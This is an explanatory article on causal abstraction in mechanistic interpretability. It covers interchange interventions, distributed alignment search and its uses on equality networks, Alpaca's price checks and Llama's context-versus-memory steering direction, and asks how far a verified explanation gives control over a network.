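# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions: whether a verified explanation of a neural network gives control over it

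## What makes a simple explanation of a network causally correct

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. It grew out of general work on causality in systems such as gases, brains and electorates. Researchers now also use it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network carries out internally. A researcher proposes a short algorithm as an explanation, pairs each of its variables with some part of the network, then alters both in matching ways and checks whether the effects match. The usual way to alter the network is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another. An explanation that passes many such tests has better support than one that just fits the network's outputs.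 The theory only partly settles whether such an explanation also lets people change what the network does.

A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. The numbers at a given place in the network, for a given input, are its state there. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each of which holds 768 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers in one sense already know every causal fact about a network, since they can read and overwrite each number exactly, but they lack a description at a level where a person can follow the reasoning.

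The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account ties causes to what would change if someone altered something. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) states the criterion that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. On this view, explaining an output means knowing what the output would have been if something inside the network had been different. Millière and Buckner add that such explanations reveal opportunities for manipulation and control, which a mere redescription does not. This is the source of the expectation that explaining a network and controlling it go together. The account also separates information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. Millière and Buckner give the example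 of someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

### Two models and the maps between them

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that compute each one from others. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Adding x and y first and then z gives a small causal model with two rules, S = x + y and output = S + z. Intervening on S means replacing its rule with a chosen value and computing everything that depends on S as usual. With z = 3, setting S to 9 gives an output of 12, whatever x and y are.

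The network is also a causal model, but a much larger one, whose variables are neurons and whose rules come from its weights. The proposed explanation is a high-level model, the network is a low-level model, and the explanation is correct if the two correspond in the right way.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out the basic condition, which they call exact transformation. It needs two maps, for which Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, use convenient names. The state map, τ, takes a complete state of the low-level model and returns the values of the high-level variables. The intervention map, ω, takes an intervention on the low-level model and returns one on the high-level model. Write L(i) for the complete state of the low-level model after intervention i, and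 H(j) for the complete state of the high-level model after intervention j. The condition is then

τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)), for every permitted intervention i.

On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and lets the simple model run. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes from the same starting point that have to end in the same place. (Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for probability distributions. A network's computation from input to output is deterministic, so the 2025 version by Geiger and colleagues drops the probabilities.)

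Many plausible high-level variables fail this condition. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total blood cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, and according to current medical consensus, LDL raises the risk while HDL lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no rule from total cholesterol to heart disease can be right for both. Trials of the effect of total cholesterol contradicted one another. The state map is well defined, but it groups together states with different consequences.

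Beckers and Halpern showed with examples that exact transformation is still too easy to satisfy. Two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one setting that ever occurs. In a less trivial case, each model has two binary variables. X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two are independent in the second. The permitted interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. If the intervention map translates "set X₁ to 1" as "set both to 1", everything matches in both directions. But the second model has no causal link from X₁ to X₂, and the intervention map reproduces the effect of that link by setting both variables.

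Their remedy is to derive the intervention map from the state map instead of choosing it freely. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if the state map takes the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention exactly onto the high-level states compatible with the high-level one. In their voting example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each group's total of "yes" votes. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so that intervention has a high-level counterpart. Fixing only one vote at "yes" has none, because the total could still be anywhere from 1 to 33.

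Constructive abstraction, the version that matters most for neural networks, also requires the low-level variables to fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the explanation ignores. Each high-level variable gets its value only from its own group. In the addition network, one set of neurons determines S and a separate set determines z. Beckers and Halpern expected this notion to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats it as perhaps the paradigmatic one. The connections between groups can be much simpler than those between neurons. Even if every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, S may depend only on x and y.

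In real networks, each concept is usually spread over many neurons, which it shares with other concepts. Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore first re-express the network's state using an alignment map, an invertible function such as a rotation, so that a variable can have its own coordinates. They prove that an invertible re-expression loses no causal information, so constructive abstraction can apply to the re-expressed network. Researchers usually have to learn the map from data, and the theory alone doesn't limit how complicated it can be.

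### Copying a state from one input to another

Testing this requires interventions with a clear meaning. If we write arbitrary numbers into a layer, we don't know which value of S they represent. An interchange intervention instead uses a state that the network itself produced. We run the network on a source input, record the state at the chosen place, then run the network on a base input with that state written in at the same place. Because we know the source input, we know which value of S the state should represent.

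In the example of Geiger and colleagues (2021), the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S = 4 + 5 = 9. In the high-level model, setting S to 9 while z stays at 3 gives 12. If the chosen place in the network carries S, copying its state from the source to the base must also make the network output 12, which differs from both the base's sum (6) and the source's (15).

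A single successful swap proves less than it seems to. The table shows the output the swap would produce for several things the copied place might carry, first with the source above and then with another source, (2, 4, 7), and the same base.

| What the copied place carries | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| x alone | 9 | 7 |
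| y alone | 9 | 8 |
| z alone | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

An output of 12 from the first source rules out a place that holds one digit or the whole sum. The place could still hold any of the three partial sums, because each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. The second source distinguishes all eight possibilities. The choice of pairs therefore matters a good deal, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) notes that the theory does not specify which to use.

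Testing every possible pair of inputs would not rule out that the place holds x and y side by side, not yet added, because copying both digits has the same effect as copying their sum. The explanation is still correct under the definition, since the state map may send "4 and 5" and "3 and 6" to the same value, 9, and nothing later in the computation is inconsistent with that. "The network carries S here" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. It means that the state there fixes S and that the output depends on that state only through S, but the addition itself may happen later.

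With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. Geiger and colleagues (2021) show that if the swap and the corresponding swaps for z give the predicted output on every pair, the two-step algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The proof works because the permitted interventions only set the hidden places to states that some input produces, so testing every pair covers them all.

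Researchers can run this check in full on small enough problems. Geiger and colleagues (2025) set the weights of a small network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes, answering "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has a variable for each pair, which is true if the two shapes are the same. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 interventions with one source input and 531,441 with two (one for each variable). In their code, the network and the high-level model agree on every intervention. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to do this.

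### What an exact match guarantees about control

Suppose the addition network passes the test on all million pairs. Anyone can then make it proceed as though its first two digits summed to 9 by running an input with x + y = 9, saving the state at the place that carries S, and writing that state into a later run. Two digits have 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, so 19 stored states cover every value of S, regardless of which input each state came from. This is a control handle, a place in the network together with a rule for editing it that sets the behaviour as intended.

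The guarantee comes from the definition of exact transformation, in which Rubenstein and colleagues require the intervention map to reach every permitted intervention on the high-level model, so that each has at least one low-level counterpart. If a person can carry out the low-level interventions, they can also carry out the high-level ones. This holds in a network, where overwriting a state takes a few lines of code. Saulus and colleagues describe the hope behind much of this work in the same way: once researchers know the high-level computation, they can translate a change to one of its variables into a change to neurons, and so steer the model.

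How far the guarantee reaches depends on which interventions are permitted. Beckers and Halpern suggest that these might be the ones under our control, but this is not part of the definition, and Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples stop being exact if the set is larger. The set is narrow for interchange interventions. In the construction of Geiger and colleagues (2025), the state map for a hidden variable covers only states that occur on some input. It has no translation for a stored state multiplied by three, or for the midpoint between the states for 8 and 9. Even a perfect match implies nothing about what the network will do with either of these, or about an S of 25, which no pair of digits produces.

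The guarantee also covers only what the high-level model contains. A language model that can add digits does many other things, and the addition algorithm has no variables for them. If writing in a new value for S also made the language model switch to French in its next sentence, the equation would still hold as long as the sum was right. That side effect may not matter to someone who wants to understand addition, but it does matter to someone who wants to edit a working system.

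*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to raise a more basic worry about what counts as carrying out an intervention. Sofia believes that A causes B and tells Omar to intervene on B, which her model implies will leave A unchanged. Omar's first attempt does not give B the value she asked for, so she has him try again. His second attempt does, but A changes too, and Sofia replies that he failed to carry out the intervention she meant because he also intervened on A. When the prediction finally comes true, she declares her model confirmed. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if actions are interpreted in Sofia's way, no experiment can count against any causal model that fits the data collected without interventions.

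An edit to a network is much better defined than what Omar did. Once the alignment is fixed, the researcher specifies a place in the network and copies its state, and the output either matches the prediction or does not. But the problem returns if the researcher can keep adjusting which part of the state counts as S until the predictions come true. Searching over alignments is harmless as long as the result is then tested on pairs that were not used in the search, and the search did not have so much freedom that it could have succeeded on any network.

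### What a measured accuracy leaves open

Trained networks almost never match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers report a score. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

IIA = (tested pairs on which the two outputs agree) ÷ (all tested pairs).

If the base and source are always the same input, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the same as ordinary accuracy on the task. An IIA of 100% on every possible pair would mean the exact relation holds, but a score on a sample is only an average over the values and inputs the researcher tried.

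IIA is an average, so it can be high even when swaps give no control over whether a variable takes a particular value. Suppose every swap in the addition network works except those meant to change S to 18 from another value. Only 10 of the 1,000 inputs have x + y = 18, so 9,900 of the million pairs fail and the IIA is still just over 99%. Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention an alternative by Beckers and co-workers that scores the worst intervention and would reveal this failure, but work on neural networks mostly reports the average.

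Low scores also need a baseline. A place with no effect on the output still passes whenever base and source share the same value of the variable, because the high-level model then predicts no change. This happens on 6.7% of pairs for S in the addition task, but on half of pairs for a true-or-false variable whose values are equally common, so an IIA of 50% for such a variable may not be evidence of any causal effect. Geiger and colleagues (2021) guarded against this by singling out "impactful" pairs, on which the high-level model predicts a changed output.

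Their main experiment used pairs of sentences with many quantifiers and negations, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on BERT, a language model from Google, got 88% of the test items right. The high-level model computed the logical relation between two matching phrases and used it to reach the verdict. The researchers sampled 1,000 examples and ran swaps on all million ordered pairs, then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded and at least one was impactful. For almost all the phrases they tried, they found such a set covering a significant number of the examples, though never all of them. They also trained probes, which are separate classifiers that predict a variable from the network's states. For the relation between the object phrases, probes succeeded at nearly every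 place examined but swaps succeeded at only a few, so the information was present in many places where the output didn't depend on it.

Pîslar and colleagues tested the three-number example on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then searched each layer for a part of the state that would behave as x + y. They could find x, y and z separately up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. In between, x + y scored better than the other partial sums, but its IIA stayed at intermediate values. It probably scored better because the model reads from left to right and has seen x but not z when it processes y. So a network can do the task without error and still match the obvious two-step algorithm only some of the time.

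One explanation, the model whose single hidden variable is the entire sum x + y + z, did score perfectly at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it doesn't describe how the network computes the sum. It does give a kind of control, since copying the right part of the state from the source run into the base run replaces the base's answer with the source's. But running the network on the source input produces the same answer, and the perfect score doesn't show how to change one step of the calculation while leaving the others alone.

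A high IIA is therefore evidence for a description, and how much control comes with it depends on facts that the score does not settle. Four questions bring them out:

1. Does the network itself use the variable? An edit may move the output through a route that stays idle when the network runs undisturbed.
2. Can someone set the variable without a source input? Copying a state requires another input that already has the wanted value. A control handle needs a rule that goes from the value to the edit, as the 19 stored states do for S.
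3. Does the rest of the behaviour stay the same? IIA compares the outputs that the high-level model predicts, and side effects elsewhere cost it nothing.
4. Does the effect hold on new inputs, including ones unlike those that the researcher used to find the place and choose the edit?

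## Equality judgements and price checks: learning where a variable is held

The swaps in the addition example copied whole neurons, which can only work if S has some neurons to itself. Training gives a network no particular reason to arrange things that way. Suppose the hidden layer consists of two neurons, and instead of S and z they hold

u = (S + z)/√2 and v = (S − z)/√2.

The layer still holds both S and z, since S = (u + v)/√2 and z = (u − v)/√2, and the network gets its output, S + z, by multiplying u by √2. With the same base and source as before, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), putting the source's S into the base run should again give 12. But the output depends only on u, so swapping u gives 15, with or without v, and swapping v alone leaves the output at 6. A researcher who tried every set of neurons would conclude that nothing in this layer carries S.

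That would be a mistake. If we convert both states back to S and z, swap S, and convert the result to u and v, the base run gets u = 12/√2 and v = 6/√2 and outputs 12. Neither neuron takes its new value on either of the two inputs, so copying neurons could not have produced this state. Although the output depends only on u, the swap needs both neurons because u alone doesn't determine the source's S.

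### Learning the rotation

In this example we knew the right coordinates because we had scrambled them ourselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns them by gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated adjustments that also trains neural networks. It goes like this:

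1. Choose a high-level model, one of its variables, and a place in the network. The state there is a list h of d numbers.
2. Start from some orthogonal d × d matrix R. Multiplying h by R re-expresses the state in new coordinates and preserves all lengths and angles. Multiplying by the transpose, Rᵀ, undoes this. (Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, and the change from u and v to S and z is strictly a reflection, but everyone says "rotation".)
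3. Reserve the first k of the new coordinates for the variable. The researcher picks k.
4. For a base b and a source s, replace those k coordinates of the base's state with the source's, and rotate back: h_new = Rᵀ(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s). Here P₁ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the opposite.
5. Let the network finish its run from h_new. The high-level model predicts an answer y\* for the same swap, and the loss for this pair is −log p(y\*), where p(y\*) is the probability that the network now gives to that answer.
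6. Adjust R to reduce the total loss over many pairs. The network and the high-level model stay frozen.
7. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in learning R.

Since P₀ and P₁ together keep every coordinate, the formula in step 4 is the same as

h_new = h_b + RᵀP₁R(h_s − h_b).

So the swap takes the difference between the two states, keeps the part that lies in the chosen subspace, and adds it to the base's state. If k = 1, the subspace is a single direction r of length 1, and the edit adds r times the number r · (h_s − h_b). In the example above, r is (1, 1)/√2 in terms of u and v, and the number is 6, the change in S from 3 to 9. With several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source input.

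The loss rewards a subspace only for producing the predicted answers when swapped. It doesn't measure whether the network relies on that subspace when nobody is editing it. This makes step 7 important, but testing on new pairs of the same kind can only expose overfitting to the training pairs. Researchers still use the method in this form. For instance, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same swap formula to how language models handle pronouns.

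### Are the two pairs alike?

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the equality task from the previous section, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. The network has three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons and receives each object as a vector of random numbers. After training on 1.92 million examples, it got every test item right, including those with objects that weren't in its training data.

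They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first has two variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does. The second has only the variable for the left pair. The third just stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. For each one they learned rotations on 640,000 swaps, with these results:

| Neurons per layer | Subspace size per variable | Both equalities, layer 1 | Both equalities, layer 2 | Both equalities, layer 3 | Left equality, layer 1 | First object, layer 1 |
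|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Search over groups of neurons | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In layer 1 the two equality variables fit almost perfectly, and even a single direction for each gives 0.88, where chance is 0.50. By layer 3 they can no longer be swapped separately, presumably because the network has combined them into the answer. The model that stores the first object stays at chance.

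With 16 neurons and a subspace size of 8, left equality alone scores 0.90, but the two equalities together score 1.00. Any subspace that works for the left variable when both are included should also work when it is the only variable. So the search probably missed a better rotation, even though the table reports the best of three runs. A low DAS score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the search may have missed a subspace that works.

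The scores in the table are for the same swaps that DAS learned from. This would be a serious problem if there were few swaps, but memorisation is unlikely here because a 16 × 16 rotation has only 120 free parameters and there are 640,000 swaps. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) repeated the experiment in *PLOT* with ten networks of their own and separate test pairs, and DAS scored 0.997.

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for left equality holds the result of the comparison or just the two objects side by side. Swaps usually leave this kind of question open, as with x and y in the addition network. The researchers kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one inside the subspace, looking for a part that carries the first object. They found none (0.50 to 0.51), so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself, at least as far as a linear map can detect.

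The same check gave the opposite result on a language task. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable, the IIA was 1.00. But half of the subspace for word entailment carried the identity of a word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so they call this subspace a "data structure" that contains two words. The perfect score was compatible with the subspace holding either an entailment relation or a pair of words. The difference matters to someone who wants to edit the model, because a subspace that holds a pair of words would also allow changing just one of them.

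Without rotation, neurons scored poorly in the older table partly because the search over them was weak. It considered only groups of adjacent neurons, because a layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million different sets of 16. Chang and colleagues later reached 0.993 on the equality task without any rotation. Their edits move each neuron part of the way to its source value, all the way, or beyond it, depending on that neuron's weight.

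But weighted edits to neurons don't always work. In the addition example, only u affects the output. It would have to move 2/3 of the way to its source value for the source (4, 5, 6) but 3/7 of the way for (2, 4, 7), so no fixed weight gives the right sum for both. A true-or-false variable is presumably easier to edit this way, because the edit only has to move the network past a threshold.

To check the method, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as reassurance that DAS does not build new behaviour out of random structure. I think the result supports that only for small networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) returns to the same task with maps that need not be linear.

 

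### Price checks in a language model

DAS leaves the researcher to choose k. For a state of 1,024 numbers, that could in principle mean 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a method they call Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Instead of either swapping a coordinate or leaving it alone, they mix the two values. Coordinate i takes a share mᵢ from the source and 1 − mᵢ from the base, where

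mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((c − i)/β).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the share is large between the boundaries a and c and small outside them. Gradient descent can then move the boundaries, because shifting one slightly changes the output slightly. The number β sets how blurred the boundaries are and falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. At first, a coordinate 50 places inside a boundary takes about 73% of its value from the source if the other boundary is far away. By the end, a coordinate one place inside takes almost all of its value from the source. For the final test, the researchers round every share to 0 or 1, which turns the edit back into an ordinary swap.

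They applied this to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The instruction gave a price range and told Alpaca to say yes if an amount fell within it and no otherwise. With a range of $1.30 to $8.55, the right answer is "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50. Alpaca got 85% of such questions right without any extra training. Four candidate algorithms would all get 100%:

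| Candidate algorithm | Hidden variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

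One of their examples shows what a successful swap involves. The base has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, which is too low. The source has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and an amount of $9.50, which is too high. The answer to both is "No", but the source's amount is above its lower limit. If the swap transfers only that fact to the base run, the answer should change to "Yes", whereas copying the source's answer would leave it at "No".

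The first two algorithms passed, scoring at or above Alpaca's own accuracy. Scores can exceed that accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached by itself. The variables were clearest in layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount, and appeared again later at the final token, from which Alpaca produces its answer. In the successful runs, each variable took up roughly 200 to 400 of the state's 4,096 coordinates (5–10%).

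Wu and colleagues call the other two algorithms inaccurate, and their scores are not far above the baseline. But the researchers searched only the tokens from the amount onwards, and Alpaca might compute a midpoint earlier, when it processes the limits. They acknowledge that failing to find a variable doesn't prove its absence.

The rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries and the training set only 20,000 examples, so there is far more room for overfitting than in the equality networks. Changed instructions give a stronger test than new pairs of the same kind, and the researchers tried several without learning a new rotation:

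- After learning the left-boundary variable with a range of $5.49 to $8.49, they changed the range to $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 with the first range and 0.95 with the second.
- They put one of 20 irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, such as a remark about rhinos playing hide and seek. The best IIA for the two-boundary algorithm fell from 0.86 to 0.83.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best IIA was again 0.83, and the loss was mainly in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca seems to settle on the words of its answer.

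They also tested the two-boundary algorithm on 1,000 questions that Alpaca gets wrong. The IIA was 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca often goes through the same steps and narrowly misses the right answer. On a LLaMA with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the level of the two rejected algorithms, but this fell to 0 under the changed instructions. That contrast is the best evidence that the boundary variables belong to Alpaca and are not products of the search.

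None of this work used the variables to change what a model does outside a test. Wu and colleagues didn't try to correct Alpaca's mistakes or make it apply a different rule, and no later work seems to have used the variables in Alpaca or the equality networks this way.

The lower-limit variable may still offer a way to control Alpaca, because it has only two values. Someone could save the contents of its subspace from one run in which the amount was above the limit and write them into every later run, which should stop Alpaca from enforcing the lower limit. Swaps between questions with different ranges already worked, which is encouraging. But the IIA of 0.90 is an average over many sources, and nobody has checked whether a single stored state works as well, or what else changes when it stays in place through a longer answer. Even if the method worked, it would be of little use for correcting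 errors, since anyone who can work out the right value of the variable can also work out the answer.

### What the search costs

Boundless DAS removes the search over subspace sizes, but the researcher still has to find the right layer and token. Each search on Alpaca took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor, and the whole project took about two weeks on 16 of them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still used 1,188 training runs to try every layer at two or three token positions, for several models and four kinds of task.

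PLOT, the method of Chang and colleagues, reduces this computation by ruling out most places before learning any rotation. It swaps the state at each candidate place over a set of input pairs and records how the output changes. These changes form the place's signature. Each high-level variable gets a signature in the same way, from swaps in the high-level model. PLOT then matches the two sets of signatures using optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. It can begin with whole layers and then look for smaller parts within the best ones. Finally, it either turns the match into an edit or runs DAS on the chosen layer.

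On the equality task this took 4 seconds, compared with 184 seconds for a DAS search over all layers and subspace sizes. The next test used a small recurrent network that adds two four-bit binary numbers. The variables are the carries from one digit to the next. DAS scored 0.991 whether it searched every step or only the steps PLOT had picked, but the narrower search cut the time from 55 seconds to 15. PLOT's edits without DAS scored at most 0.936.

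PLOT saved more time on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model from Google, which answered multiple-choice questions about colours. A full DAS search took about 510 minutes and scored 0.896 on average. With PLOT choosing the layers, DAS took 25 minutes and scored 0.875. Most of the loss was on one variable, the position of the correct choice in the list, for which the IIA fell from 0.92 to 0.88. PLOT's best edits without DAS scored only 0.76 on that variable, so the learned rotation still helped with the harder variable. Most of the time in the full search went on layers that weren't useful.

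### How far to trust a score

A measured IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to attach guarantees to such estimates. In the simplest case the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance and draws them independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score is then within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. Alpaca's test set had 1,000 examples, so at 95% confidence the margin is 0.043 either way. This holds for a single place chosen beforehand, whereas the table above gives the best score over many places. A simple correction divides δ by the number of candidates. If there had been 100, the margin would be 0.064, which is still just enough to separate the 0.86 of the two-boundary algorithm from the 0.72 of bracket identity. Sampling error is probably not the main worry about the Alpaca result.

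Researchers often check the score as it comes in and stop once it seems good enough, which makes the formula above invalid. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose margins hold at every sample size at once, so researchers can stop at any time. The method also lets them focus on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight each result to correct for choosing those swaps more often. Versions that account for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest version.

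Asiaee tried this on circuits in GPT-2 small and on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, though not on rotations learned by DAS. One of the simplified networks keeps 256 of the original's 512 units in a layer. The two networks agreed 69% of the time when each test swapped about half of those units, and 99% when it swapped about a tenth. In the second case, 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 0.90. Agreement therefore depends on which interventions are tested, and a guarantee covers only the kind that the researcher has declared. Asiaee states explicitly that a guarantee doesn't establish whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

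Even a precise average can hide a simple pattern in the failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", in which each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. They then used DAS to look for the final answer and found a place in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped inputs by whether swaps between them succeeded in both directions, they found two groups, one in which "A and B" was false and one in which it was true. Swaps within a group nearly always worked, while swaps between the groups often failed. From the average alone, one might have concluded that this place held a somewhat noisy copy of the answer.

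The likely reason is that the place carries only C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so copying one copies the other. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is. A swap goes wrong only if the two inputs differ on "A and B" and C is false in the source. If A, B and C are each true half the time, this happens on 3 pairs in 16. A place that carried C perfectly would then score 0.81 as a carrier of the answer, close to the measured score. Edits at this place to set the model's answer would therefore fail on a particular kind of input, not at random. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers that predict which group a new input belongs to, so in a case like this, a user can tell in advance which swaps to rely on.

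## Context or memory: one direction that decides which source a model trusts

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, went further than the work on Alpaca by using the variable they found to control the model. The variable determines whether a language model answers a question from the text in its prompt (the context) or from what it learned in training (its memory). Setting it is useful in practice because someone who supplies an up-to-date document wants the model to rely on it even where its memory disagrees, while someone who supplies a misleading article may want the model to rely on its memory.

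In their task, the context makes a false claim, such as that Paris is in England, and the question asks where Paris is. An instruction tells the model either to use only the context, which makes "England" the right answer, or to ignore it, which makes "France" right. Pair accuracy counts an example as correct only if the model gets it right under both instructions:

pair accuracy = (examples right under both instructions) ÷ (all examples).

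On this strict measure, a model that always repeats the context gets half of the individual answers right but scores 0, and one that picks between the two answers at random scores about 25%.

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples of the task, with false paragraphs written by another language model, and it reached a pair accuracy of about 90%. With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, it reached 88%.

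### Finding where the choice happens

The researchers assume that, to solve the task, a model must at least recall the stored answer, read the context's answer, and choose between them. They treat these steps as variables in a high-level model but don't specify their order or the rules connecting them. So they look for the variables, especially the choice, without testing a complete algorithm.

They began with the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Base and source had the same context and question and differed only in the instruction, so copying the right outputs at the last token should flip the answer. With 32 layers, there are over four billion sets of layers one could copy. Their search needs far fewer runs:

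1. Copy the outputs of the lowest layers, adding one layer at a time, until the source's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 somewhere in the network. (To read this off midway, they use a patchscope, a method that has the model translate one of its own internal states into a word.)
2. Drop layers from the bottom of this range for as long as the probability stays that high.
3. If later layers suppress the source's answer, copy those as well, until that answer leads the base's by 0.3 in the final output.

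Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the choice in both directions. When the choice flipped towards the context, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the copied layers apparently hadn't supplied the answer itself.

Swapping activations between prompts with the same instruction but different answers showed which layers bring in each answer. Swapping only the layers after 23 can transfer the context's answer. The stored answer enters mainly in layers 13 to 18, and neither answer transfers well without layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 reads which source was chosen and loads the matching answer. This explanation fits the context's answer better than the stored one, which enters in much the same layers as the choice.

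### From a swap to a fixed value

They then learned a one-dimensional subspace, a single direction r, in the state after layer 16 at the last token, using an objective like that of distributed alignment search (DAS). They trained it on examples that the fine-tuned model already got right under both instructions.

In a swap along a single direction, the source contributes just one number, r · h_s. If that number is similar for all prompts with the same instruction, a constant c can stand in for it:

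h_new = h + (c − r · h) r.

For Llama, c = 6 makes the model follow the context and c = −6 makes it answer from memory. The researchers picked these values on a validation set. If a state has the value 2 along r and we want an answer from memory, the edit subtracts 8r to bring it to −6. The edit needs no source input, and the researchers also removed the written instruction from the prompt.

With the fixed values, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The edit changes only one direction in one layer.

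Using a fixed value also tests the explanation better than a swap does. A swapped state could carry information about the source's particular answer, but the number 6 can't, because it is the same whether the question is about Paris or Bamako. The direction must therefore affect which answer the model chooses, and the model must get the answer itself from somewhere else.

### Models that never learned the task

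Minder and colleagues also used the same direction in other versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On the instruct model without fine-tuning, steering gave a pair accuracy of 73%, far higher than the written instruction did. The prompt still included a request to consider the context, so steering toward memory had to counteract that request.

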